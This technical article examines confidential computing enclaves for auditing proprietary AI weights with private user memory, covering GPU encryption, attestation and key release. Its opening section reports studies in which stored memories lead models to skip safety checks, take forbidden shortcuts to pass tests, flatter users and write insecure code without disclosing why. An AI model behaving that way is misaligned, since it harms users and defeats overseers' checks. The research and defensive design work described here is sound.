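# Confidential Computing Enclaves for Testing Proprietary AI Weights Together with Private User Memory

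## Why testing a personalised AI system exposes weights, user memory and test questions

Confidential computing is a family of hardware techniques that keep data secret while a computer is working on them. Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before computing with them, and whoever operates the machine can then read them. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by running the computation in an enclave, or trusted execution environment, which the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter its memory.

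One proposed use of enclaves is to let people outside the company that makes an AI assistant test it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters called weights. Developers spend heavily to produce these weights, and leading developers seldom let them leave their own servers. They test their models before release, and some invite outside auditors to do the same. But a person uses the model together with a store of information about them, and this combination may behave differently from the model that was tested. Checking whether it does requires bringing the developer's weights, a user's private memory and the auditor's unpublished questions together in one computation, and each owner has good reason not to show their part to the others.

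### What an assistant stores about its user

User state is everything that makes one user's assistant differ from the base model. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, library files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks with software tools, also keep task histories and reflective notes, according to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026).

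Most user memory reaches the model as plain text. In the simplest design, which *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes as common in deployed assistants, the software places the stored statements M about a user before the new question q, and the model answers the joined text [M ‖ q]. This leaves the weights unchanged. Researchers also personalise models by fitting a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to each user. In the method that *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) examines, a frozen weight matrix receives a user-specific correction D = sBA, where s is a scaling factor and A and B are thin matrices with far fewer entries than the frozen matrix. The adapter is also user state, though people cannot read it like text.

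The readable part of user memory is often intimate. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in career decisions. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five commercial assistants with invented personas and found that the memory shown to users revealed about 20% less than the assistants had stored.

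### What a test without memory can miss

The clearest evidence that memory changes safety-relevant behaviour comes from *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026). Its experiments, which involved no attacker, began with a model doing a trivial coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied that it didn't need to keep asking, and the model wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded that note into a new session with a high-stakes task, such as a payment change, in which a simple check would have revealed a problem. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the check in fewer than 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81% and Opus in 35 to 58%, depending on the set of tasks.

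Using a stronger model does not reliably prevent this. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues gave models programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so that passing requires a forbidden shortcut. Notes from earlier, legitimate test repairs raised the cheating rate of Claude Opus 4.8 from 29% to 74%, but that of Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the comparison, only from 18% to 19%. Yet when Fable 5 had notes from users who had complained about uncritical feedback, it alleged flaws in 54% of sound arguments, against at most 4% without notes. Testers therefore have to measure which behaviours shift in each model. All of these memories came from scripted sessions, and Liang and colleagues leave deployed memory systems with real users to future work. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested deployed assistants in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, but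 they also planted the memories. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok to remember insecure coding preferences, and in later sessions the rate of vulnerable code rose by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, depending on the assistant and the programming language. ChatGPT and Gemini rarely mentioned that a memory had influenced the code.

Evidence from real users is thinner and more mixed. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a study chatbot for two weeks, then gave several models a memory profile drawn from each student's conversations. Overly agreeable personal advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, with no significant change for GPT 5.1. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini to paste prompts into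 their own accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time in a test without memory and 35% of the time in the users' accounts. The difference is harmless in itself, but it shows that the memory-free test did not reflect the product these people were using. PersistBench reports far higher failure rates across 18 models (a median of 53% for irrelevant memories leaking into answers and 97% for undue agreement), but its cases were selected by searching for ones that provoke failure, so these rates are weak evidence of how often such failures occur in everyday use.

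An auditor could avoid the privacy problem by inventing the users, which is cheap and worth doing, and which Wang, Ho and Koyejo recommend. But someone still has to check the invented users against real ones. Of the three ways Wang, Ho and Koyejo simulated users, two produced less varied answers than real accounts did, and the third tended to produce more varied ones. *MemAudit* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic users, warns that its results do not cover all real behaviour, especially that of multilingual, very private or fast-changing users.

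Copying a real user's past conversations into an ordinary prompt is not a full substitute either, because distilling conversations into memories itself changes how a model behaves. According to *Recalling Too Well* (2026), this step substantially increases a model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes, compared with giving it the chat history itself. The surrounding software also affects results, even with memory switched off. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts to chat products and to the matching APIs, which other software uses to reach a model. The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and no combination of exposed settings reliably closed the gap, although the researchers could not confirm that both routes led to exactly the same version of each model. A faithful test therefore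 needs both the weights and the developer's inference code, the software that turns weights, memory and a question into an answer.

### Three secrets and the ordinary ways of losing them

The developer's secrets are the weights and the inference code. The user's secrets are the user state and any answer that reflects it. The auditor's secrets are the test questions and often the scoring method.

The auditor's claim to secrecy is the least obvious of these, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues for it. A developer that sees the questions can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a good score then no longer shows general ability. Even a developer that knows only the metric can tune a system to it. The paper cites the Volkswagen cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and changed the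 engine's behaviour to pass it, and notes that an AI developer would not need to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place. Questions about cyberattacks or other security matters may also be dangerous to circulate.

In their formal statement, P is the information a party wants to keep private and R is the information it requires from the other side, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P(M) ∩ R(E) and P(E) ∩ R(M) are both non-empty, meaning each side needs something the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need the weights or the exact model version. The owner may need assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds, but watching the evaluator work would reveal the test questions. A test with memory adds a third party, the user, whose private information the test requires and who requires nothing secret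 in return.

Each existing way of testing exposes the weights, the user's memory or the test questions. Auditors usually test through the developer's own interface, which keeps the weights with the developer but sends every question through the developer's servers. Developers offer contracts and promises not to keep logs, but an auditor cannot verify that they comply. For this reason, the ARC-AGI team tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions from its reasoning benchmark and held back the fully private set. Testing with a user's memory adds a further exposure, because either the auditor works inside the user's account and can read whatever the assistant brings up, or the user pastes in the prompts and sees them too.

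If the company hands its weights to the auditor instead, the test questions stay private but the weights are exposed. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes this historical choice at Google, where either the evaluator gave up its prompts or the company risked its intellectual property. The weights and inference code also don't include user state, so the company would have to hand over users' data too.

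People sometimes hand over their data. Participants in the study by Dash and colleagues used their European right of access to obtain their ChatGPT histories, then donated them. Participants in the study by Jain and colleagues signed a consent form and could strike out exchanges, which six of them did. The auditor then reads everything that remains. The exported data may also omit some of what the assistant stores, and the auditor still needs a model to load it into, which requires one of the other two arrangements.

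One objection to hiding tests from developers is that secret tests are hard for anyone to scrutinise. Another is that developers know best how to get the most out of their own models. Anthropic remarked after one outside audit that it could have helped more had it known the auditor's methods. Bucknall and colleagues answer that an accreditation body could vouch for auditors and that fuller information about the model could replace much of the collaboration with developers. The objection about expertise is strong when the aim is to find the limit of a model's abilities, but weaker when the aim is to compare one system with and without memory, because flaws in the test affect both conditions.

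### What an enclave promises

A neutral intermediary could solve the problem if everyone trusted it to see everything. An enclave is meant to make that intermediary unnecessary. The developer, users and auditor each send in their data encrypted, and the hardware is meant to prevent anyone outside, including the machine's administrator, from reading the decrypted contents. Only the agreed results come out. Google's pilot with a Gemini model relied on this protection to keep weights and test prompts apart.

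That promise is not enough by itself, because a program inside the enclave could copy every question into its output. The other promise is that the enclave runs the stated program. The chip issues a signed report, called an attestation, that identifies the software in the enclave, and each party checks the report before releasing the key to its data. The parties must still make sure that the program is harmless and that the weights inside it are the ones used to serve the public.

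The hardware adds two more parties: the host, which physically operates the machine, and the chip maker, whose signature the attestation depends on.

| Party | What it protects | Whom it fears |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights and inference code | The auditor and the host, if either could copy them |
| User | Memories, conversations, files, and answers that reflect them | The auditor, the host and anyone who reads the results; the developer, where the test would tell it something new |
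| Auditor | Test questions and scoring method | The developer, and a host that cooperates with it |
| Host | Its machines and its other customers' data | Whoever supplies code that it cannot inspect |
| Chip maker | Its signing keys and its reputation | Anyone with physical access who tries to extract a key from a chip |

One company can fill two of these roles, as Google did in its pilot by supplying both the model and the cloud. The user's row needs a qualification because, in an ordinary cloud service, the developer already holds the user state, and OpenAI may train on remembered information when a setting allows it. An enclave can keep an audit from exposing this data to more parties, but it cannot undo the developer's existing access.

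How much an auditor asks to see also matters. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access:

- Black-box: the auditor sends prompts and reads the outputs.
- Grey-box: the auditor also sees some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
- White-box: the auditor has full access, including internal activations and gradients, and can retrain the model.

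Deeper access finds more and leaks more. Word probabilities alone can be enough to work out details of a model's architecture.

### A hypothetical audit

Suppose that 300 users of one assistant consent to a test and that an auditor has 200 unpublished prompts. The system answers each prompt once with the user's memory loaded and once with memory empty, which gives 300 × 200 × 2 = 120,000 responses. The example is invented and describes no actual audit. Black-box access would be enough for it. If f is 1 when a response fails the auditor's criterion and 0 when it passes, the average effect of memory is

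Δ = (1/60,000) Σ [f(with memory) − f(without memory)],

summed over all 60,000 pairs of user and prompt.

This pairing has a precedent in *Remembering More, Risking More*, in which Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts with a stored copy of an agent's memory and with no memory. They had seen the need for a comparison when they ran an email agent through an Enron employee's mailbox. Violations accumulated over time with or without memory because the emails themselves grew more sensitive as the company neared collapse. Their memory copies were read-only, and those in the hypothetical audit would need to be too. Otherwise, the auditor's questions would be saved in the users' memories, and each prompt would change the conditions for the next.

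A single pair of answers is weak evidence, because a model's wording varies from run to run. In the empty-memory half, no user state is loaded, so the 300 answers to each prompt differ only by chance. They show how much variation to expect without memory.

Volunteers could hardly do this by hand, because each would have to paste in 400 prompts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo stopped at 13 per person because participants dropped out of longer surveys. The result would also soon be out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes in a system or in its users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. User state can change with every conversation. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that violations due to memory became more frequent as harmless memories accumulated, so a low Δ in one month would be weak evidence about the same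 300 people six months later.

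## How enclaves protect data on CPUs and GPUs

In a server that could run the hypothetical audit, an ordinary processor (CPU) runs the operating system and inference code, while graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the model's arithmetic. Chip makers built enclaves for CPUs first. NVIDIA extended them to GPUs in 2023 with the H100, the first commercial GPU with a confidential mode, and this mode still requires a CPU enclave.

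### Encrypted virtual machines

Cloud companies divide a physical server into virtual machines, which each behave like a separate computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines and assigns them memory and processor time. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor and any administrator who controls it can read the memory of every virtual machine. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) are meant to prevent this by turning a whole virtual machine into an enclave.

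*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how a CPU encrypts an enclave's memory. The CPU gives each enclave its own temporary key. A circuit in the memory controller encrypts data leaving the chip for the memory modules and decrypts data coming back. A hypervisor that copies the enclave's memory therefore gets ciphertext, and the keys never leave the hardware.

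Encryption alone would not stop a host from tampering with data it cannot read. The host could overwrite a page of memory, restore an older copy, or swap one page for another. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), TDX hardware detects all three kinds of tampering. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends the SNP version of AMD's SEV because the original gave weaker protection against tampering.

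The host can still see when data leaves the enclave and how much. Network cards and disks cannot read the enclave's private memory, so software inside the enclave has to encrypt outgoing data and place it in ordinary memory for the devices to collect. During an audit, the host could probably use the timing and size of these transfers to count the prompts and estimate the length of each answer. It can also switch the machine off.

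The software the host loads into the enclave at startup is also visible. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI developer Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), treats this starting image as readable by everyone and warns against putting the model owner's secrets in it. To hide its inference code, a developer would have to send it in encrypted after the enclave has started, as it does with the weights, but then the auditor and the users could not read the code that handles their data.

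An enclave that encloses a whole virtual machine can run existing software unchanged. But its trusted computing base, the set of components that must all work correctly for the protection to hold, then includes the operating system and its background services. This enclave also controls the GPU, so Gu and colleagues conclude that an attacker who breaks into the enclave also defeats the GPU's protection.

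### One prompt's path through a confidential GPU

The H100 is the best example because Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, traced its behaviour independently of NVIDIA. When the GPU starts in confidential mode, it loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and a firewall closes most of the routes by which the host normally controls it. The researchers measured the firewall's effect by reading the GPU's entire 16 MB control space from the host, in about 4.2 million reads. The share of reads that returned non-zero values fell from 7.94% with confidential mode off to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, with it on. NVIDIA has not published what those locations do.

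The GPU driver, which runs inside the CPU enclave, then sets up a secure session with the GPU. The two sides use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a method for creating a shared secret over a line that others can watch. In its textbook form, one side picks a random number a and sends gᵃ mod p, and the other picks b and sends gᵇ mod p, where g and p are public. Both can then compute gᵃᵇ mod p, but an eavesdropper who sees only the two messages cannot feasibly do so. From the shared secret, the driver and the H100 derive 44 session keys for different parts of the GPU and different directions of data transfer. Before sending any work, the enclave also checks a signed report from the GPU that relies on an identity key NVIDIA fuses into each chip.

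Now suppose that a user's stored statements M and an auditor's question q arrive in the CPU enclave, each encrypted by its owner. Software in the enclave decrypts them, joins them and converts the text into numbers for the model. The GPU cannot reach into the enclave's private memory to collect these numbers. They have to pass through a staging buffer, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer: a stretch of shared memory that the host can read. Before anything enters it, the enclave encrypts the data m with the AES-GCM algorithm,

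(c, t) = AES-GCMₖ(n, m),

where k is the session key, n is a counter, c is the ciphertext and t is a tag that depends on the key and the ciphertext.

A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext c and tag t over PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and its devices. It recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the two tags differ, so the host cannot alter a prompt unnoticed. Each side advances its own copy of the counter n after every message, so an old message that the host resends fails the same check. The counter also makes identical prompts encrypt differently. This would help hide repeated questions in the hypothetical audit, which sends each of its 200 questions 600 times, although equal lengths could still hint at a repeat.

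The copy engine writes the decrypted numbers into a protected region of the GPU's memory. The weights were loaded there the same way when the model started. The GPU computes on both as plaintext, and its hardware stops the computing units from reaching memory outside the protected region. The answer goes back through the staging buffer, encrypted under a different key. When the enclave closes, the GPU deletes the session keys and wipes its memory.

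The hardware gives a user's memory the same protection as the weights, because the copy engines encrypt both the same way. It keeps the host out but does not separate the developer's, user's and auditor's data inside the enclave, so the enclave's software has to do that.

Gu and colleagues also examined six routes by which data move between the enclave and the GPU, to see what the host can still learn from them. The route for management commands encrypted their contents but not the labels around them, so a host could follow the commands and perhaps repeat, reorder or drop some. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, which makes timing a possible side channel. The signals confirming that the GPU had wiped its memory could be tampered with. None of these weaknesses revealed the text of a prompt or the value of a weight to the host.

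Chip makers plan to remove the staging buffer with a scheme called Trusted I/O, which would let the GPU read the enclave's private memory directly over a hardware-encrypted link. Gu and colleagues report that Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and their Blackwell successors still used the buffer as of NVIDIA's driver version 590. Linux gained its first support for Trusted I/O in February 2026.

### Is the GPU's own memory encrypted?

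The H100 and H200 do not encrypt the data in their GPU memory. NVIDIA relies instead on access control and on the memory chips being in the same sealed package as the processor, where it considers them safe from common tools for tapping a connection. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for a confidential AI service, incorrectly describes the H100's memory as encrypted, when the encryption covers only data on its way to that memory.

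Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encrypted links and protected memory for the B200 and B300, the main data-centre GPUs of the Blackwell generation, but do not say that the memory itself is encrypted. They mention keys for "GPU memories" in passing, but the same passage also covers Hopper, so it is poor evidence that Blackwell differs. NVIDIA (2025) does state in its release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell encrypts traffic to its memory chips, which are easier to tap because they sit outside the processor's package.

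NVIDIA says on its product page that Rubin, its newest GPU generation, protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states", but does not specify whether Rubin protects memory through encryption or access control.

| GPU | Link to the CPU | GPU memory | Links to other GPUs | Most GPUs in one enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper H100, H200 | Encrypted | Access control only | Not encrypted | 8 |
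| Blackwell B200, B300 | Encrypted | Access control; encryption not specified | Encrypted | 8 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted | Encrypted | None in confidential mode | 1 |
| Rubin, in the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | Encrypted | Protected; method not specified | Encrypted | 72 |

### Links between GPUs and between machines

Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model fill 1,000 GB, while eight H100s with 80 GB each hold only 640 GB. Such a model has to run across many GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results. These results can reflect the prompt and the user's memory as well as the weights, so the connections between GPUs need protection too.

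Hopper's protection is weakest in its multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, in which one enclave takes over all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that join them. The links to the CPU are encrypted, but traffic between the GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast interconnect, is not. Gu and colleagues attribute this choice to performance. Someone able to tap the NVLink connections or switches could read or change that traffic.

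Blackwell has encryption circuits built into NVLink. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says the company now supports enclaves of up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs, and reports running a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on B300 hardware in confidential mode. A customer gave limited outside confirmation in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, reporting that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption.

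The Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the enclave to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, which would hold far larger models than eight GPUs. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every connection among these processors. NVIDIA attributes this to the confidential computing features of its Vera CPU, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. Because NVIDIA makes both the CPUs and the GPUs, everyone involved has to trust one company for the whole machine, whereas a Hopper enclave depends on two chip makers, NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD.

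Chip makers offer less support for workloads that span more than one enclave. Large clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card copy data directly from a GPU's memory. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with confidential mode on the Hopper and Blackwell GPUs they cover. Data bound for another machine therefore has to return to the CPU enclave, where software encrypts it for the network, and this adds delay. *Confidential Inference Systems* excludes connections between accelerators from its scope. Developers whose models need several servers have to design the protection for those connections themselves.

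NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers its software for confidential containers, requires every GPU on a machine to be in confidential mode and assigned to the same virtual machine. So an auditor using that software could not use two of a server's eight GPUs while the other six served customers.

### Other accelerators and the two routes to protecting them

Developers also run models on chips other than NVIDIA's GPUs, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to bring these accelerators into an enclave. One is native support, in which the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. In the strictest version, only the accelerator can decrypt the weights and prompts, so the CPU passes along data it cannot read and needs no enclave. NVIDIA's looser version needs enclaves on both the CPU and the GPU, because the CPU decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the GPU.

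The other route bridges a CPU enclave to an accelerator that lacks a confidential mode or is not using it. The hardware or hypervisor might let only the enclave's processor cores access the accelerator, or the operator might treat the entire virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight" because data travels unencrypted from the CPU to the accelerator. It also requires isolation on the accelerator and a way to disable the accelerator's debugging tools. Bridging is the weaker choice for an audit in which the host is not trusted.

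*OpenPcc* identifies two deployed services that use other accelerators. Google's Private AI Compute combines AMD's SEV-SNP with Google's TPU chips, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses Apple's own processors. Based on the published evidence, neither fits clearly into one of the two routes. In both, the company that runs the service also supplies the hardware used to attest it, and *OpenPcc* objects that users must therefore trust the operator they were meant to be protected from. NVIDIA says Apple is now adding NVIDIA GPUs to its service. Researchers have also built confidential designs for more specialised AI chips, which Gu and colleagues note are generally easier to modify than commercial GPUs.

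NVIDIA's GPUs are therefore the practical option for most developers. A developer that serves its product on different chips might have to move the model to NVIDIA hardware for an audit, and the auditor would need evidence that the moved system behaves like the original.

### What the makers exclude

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's design is meant to resist attacks including malicious software on the host, replayed data and "basic physical attacks", such as a probe on the PCIe link or the CPU's memory connection. NVIDIA excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks from the design's scope. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening a GPU's package to probe the memory inside, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That judgement also justifies leaving GPU memory unencrypted.

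How much the exclusion matters depends on who has the machine. In Google's pilot, the developer was also the host, so the auditor wanted to hide the questions from the company with physical access. If an independent data centre were the host, the weights would be the more tempting target. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose threat model Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, aims only to make an attack by the machine's operator economically or logically unviable. This standard is reasonable for a few hundred test questions but much harder to meet for weights that a government might want to steal. The security think tank RAND, whose recommendations Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite, asks for protection against physical attacks at the highest security levels.

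The makers' promises also depend on their products having no serious flaws and on nobody having tampered with the chips before delivery. NVIDIA takes some precautions against side channels, such as turning off the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode. But Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of security flaws in TDX and SEV-SNP, and a flaw in the CPU enclave puts everything on the GPU at risk.

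With NVIDIA's newest option, "confidential bare metal", the developer runs and verifies the environment on dedicated machines, while the company that owns the machines stays outside the protected boundary. This suits a developer that wants to place its weights in someone else's data centre. It offers less to auditors because it does not by itself hide their questions or the user's memory from the developer, which operates the enclave.

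### What outsiders can check

Products can lag behind their design documents. In an August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed Blackwell enclaves with eight GPUs and encrypted NVLink among the modes that NVIDIA "currently supports". But according to NVIDIA's release notes from the same month, each enclave could use only one Blackwell GPU. A later release added the larger enclaves, so an auditor who had planned a test around the white paper would have had to wait.

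A harder problem is that much of the system is closed. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver and some attestation tools, but most of the firmware inside the GPU is secret. Gu and colleagues had to infer what its parts do by intercepting messages and comparing them with patents. NVIDIA itself assigned attestation to one security processor on the chip in a company talk and to another in its patents. The researchers' platform also allowed only one GPU per enclave, so they could discuss the protection of links between GPUs but not test it.

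The largest gap concerns CUDA, the NVIDIA software that programs use to send data and instructions to the GPU. Its central components are closed-source. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA collect session keys and call encryption functions, which is consistent with NVIDIA's description, but they could not establish that it protects everything it sends. They recorded the confidentiality and integrity of data sent through CUDA as unknown. This data includes the weights, the user's memory and the auditor's questions.

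## How attestation lets outsiders check what is running

A remote auditor cannot see whether the host has switched on any of this protection, and Bursell points out in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* that the host's own word does not prove it. Attestation relies instead on a chain of evidence from a secret in the chip to an encryption key that only the enclave holds.

### From the chip's secret to the enclave's key

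*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, describes AMD's version of the chain. During manufacturing, AMD fuses secret numbers into each processor. The processor passes these numbers and its firmware version through a one-way function to derive the private key that signs its reports, so a different firmware version produces a different key. AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key. An intermediate AMD key signs that certificate, and AMD's root key signs the intermediate key's certificate. Anyone with a copy of the root certificate can therefore trace a report back to AMD. The primer advises verifiers to store their own copy, because an attacker on the network could replace a copy downloaded at each check.

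Intel's TDX uses an extra step. The virtual machine passes its report to a separate signing enclave on the same host, which signs it with a key that Intel's certificates cover (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, *EnclaveX*, 2026).

The report's most important entry is the measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software. A hash function turns data of any length into a short number, and changing a single byte of the data changes the number. On AMD processors, a security processor updates a running hash as each page of the virtual machine's starting memory loads:

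Dᵢ = SHA-384(Dᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

SHA-384 is the hash function, and Dᵢ₋₁ is the running value before page i. Since every value depends on the one before it, the final D also changes if someone loads the same pages in another order or at other addresses. In a typical launch, the final D covers the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel and its startup options, a small starting file system and the processor's initial state.

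The AI software usually loads later, in a container, which packages an application with the libraries it needs. For the chain to cover the container, each layer must hash the next one before handing over control. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical account of Google's pilot, describes such a chain running from the firmware through the kernel and the container software to the application.

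A dishonest host could save a signed report from an honest session and present it again later. The verifier prevents this by sending a nonce, a random number used only once, which the enclave must include in its next report. AMD's reports reserve 64 bytes for data that the enclave supplies, such as the nonce.

The same 64 bytes can tie the report to an encrypted connection. When it starts, the enclave generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one in protected memory and puts a hash of the public one in the report. Without this step, a host could forward a genuine report together with a public key of its own and read everything the auditor then encrypted. In *OpenPcc*, the reserved field holds

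r = SHA-512(n ‖ K),

where n is the nonce and K is the enclave's public key. The user's software recomputes r and rejects the connection if the two values differ.

### The GPU's report and its tie to the CPU

The GPU produces its own report. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's chain has five certificates, from the company's root down to a signing key that the GPU derives from its fused secret and its firmware measurements. The report contains 64 measurement records. A verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed list of acceptable values, compares the records with it, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate. Because most of the firmware is secret, a match shows only that the GPU is running firmware NVIDIA approves.

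A valid GPU report alone does not show which CPU enclave is using the GPU. Suppose a host owns two machines. It could send the auditor a CPU report from machine A and a GPU report from machine B, both with valid signatures, while the enclave on machine A used a GPU with confidential mode off. Unless the software on machine A required a protected GPU, it would send the weights, the user's memory and the questions to an unprotected one.

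One remedy is to rely on the CPU enclave's own check of its GPU, which also uses a nonce. Outsiders then need to use the CPU's measurement to confirm that the enclave contains the software that performs this check.

Another approach is to combine the CPU and GPU evidence. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that embeds the GPU's report in the user-data field of the Intel report, so that Intel's signature covers both. *C8s* (2026), a design for running containers in enclaves, includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report for each machine. *OpenPcc* sends both reports to Intel's verification service, which returns a single signed token. Outsiders must still rely on the CPU enclave's software to have requested evidence from the GPU it actually uses, so a mistake in the CPU measurement undermines the GPU evidence too.

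### An auditor refuses an enclave

In the hypothetical audit of 300 users, the auditor has 200 unpublished prompts to protect. Before the test, it builds the agreed software from source and records the expected hashes. It then sends a nonce and receives the two reports. The values below are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Item | Expected | Reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU and GPU certificates | Traceable to the makers, not revoked | Traceable, not revoked | Pass |
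| CPU firmware version | 12 or later | 14 | Pass |
| Debug mode | Off | Off | Pass |
| Virtual machine firmware | 3fa1… | 3fa1… | Pass |
| Kernel and startup options | 92c7… | 92c7… | Pass |
| Inference container | d40b… | 71e8… | Fail |
| GPU firmware | On NVIDIA's list | On NVIDIA's list | Pass |
| Hash of nonce and public key | c65e… | c65e… | Pass |

The hardware is genuine and every signature is valid, but the auditor sends nothing because one layer differs. The auditor can't tell why from the hash. The developer might have added a line that records prompts, or only rebuilt the same container with a new timestamp. To find out, the auditor needs the source of the version that ran. If building it produces 71e8…, the auditor can compare the two versions line by line and decide whether to accept the change. Otherwise the developer has to restart the enclave with the agreed container, and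 the auditor checks it again with a new nonce.

This example assumes a system that reports each layer separately. AMD's launch hash combines all the layers it covers into one value, so an auditor could tell that something had changed but not which layer.

On AMD hardware, the enclave's owner can also sign the expected launch hash in advance, and the processor will abort the launch if the actual hash differs.

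Whoever verifies an attestation must decide how strict to be about old firmware. The *OpenPcc* prototype accepts processors with the status "OutOfDate", which is convenient for research. An auditor or developer with valuable secrets should set a minimum version, as *AMD SEV-SNP* recommends, because older firmware may have known flaws. On the CPU side, the prototype's list of checks includes only the firmware's hash, although *OpenPcc* describes measurements that also cover the kernel and application. An auditor would want all of these measurements checked against expected values.

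### Releasing the keys

Verifying a report protects nothing if the secrets are already readable on the machine. The developer therefore delivers its weights encrypted and keeps the key elsewhere until the enclave passes. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives the steps for a developer that licenses a model to a customer:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and places them in the customer's storage.
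2. It gives the key to a key broker, a program in another enclave, along with a policy that lists the acceptable software.
3. The customer's enclave fetches the encrypted weights and sends the broker its attestation.
4. The broker checks the attestation against the policy and returns the key.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

A program with different code, or with the same code and different startup options, can still fetch the encrypted weights but receives no key.

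OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has published a standard for this exchange called the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the standard's broker issues a single-use challenge, then encrypts the key to the weights so that only the attested program can decrypt it. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. The public test suite is weaker evidence because its 91 checks use synthetic attestations and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU.

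These designs concern weights, but the same method could protect user memory, with each of the 300 users releasing a key on the same conditions. *OpenPcc* comes closest to demonstrating this, because its client encrypts a user's entire prompt, which could include stored memories, to the attested key. Its experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured speed for prompts of set lengths, without real memories.

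The key also has to reach the right program inside the enclave. Confidential AI runs many containers on one confidential machine with a version of Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers. The launch measurement covers the machine's starting software but not containers that start later, so two different containers on one machine have the same attestation. If the company had relied on the launch measurement alone, any container could have collected another's key, so it had to build a separate way to identify each program.

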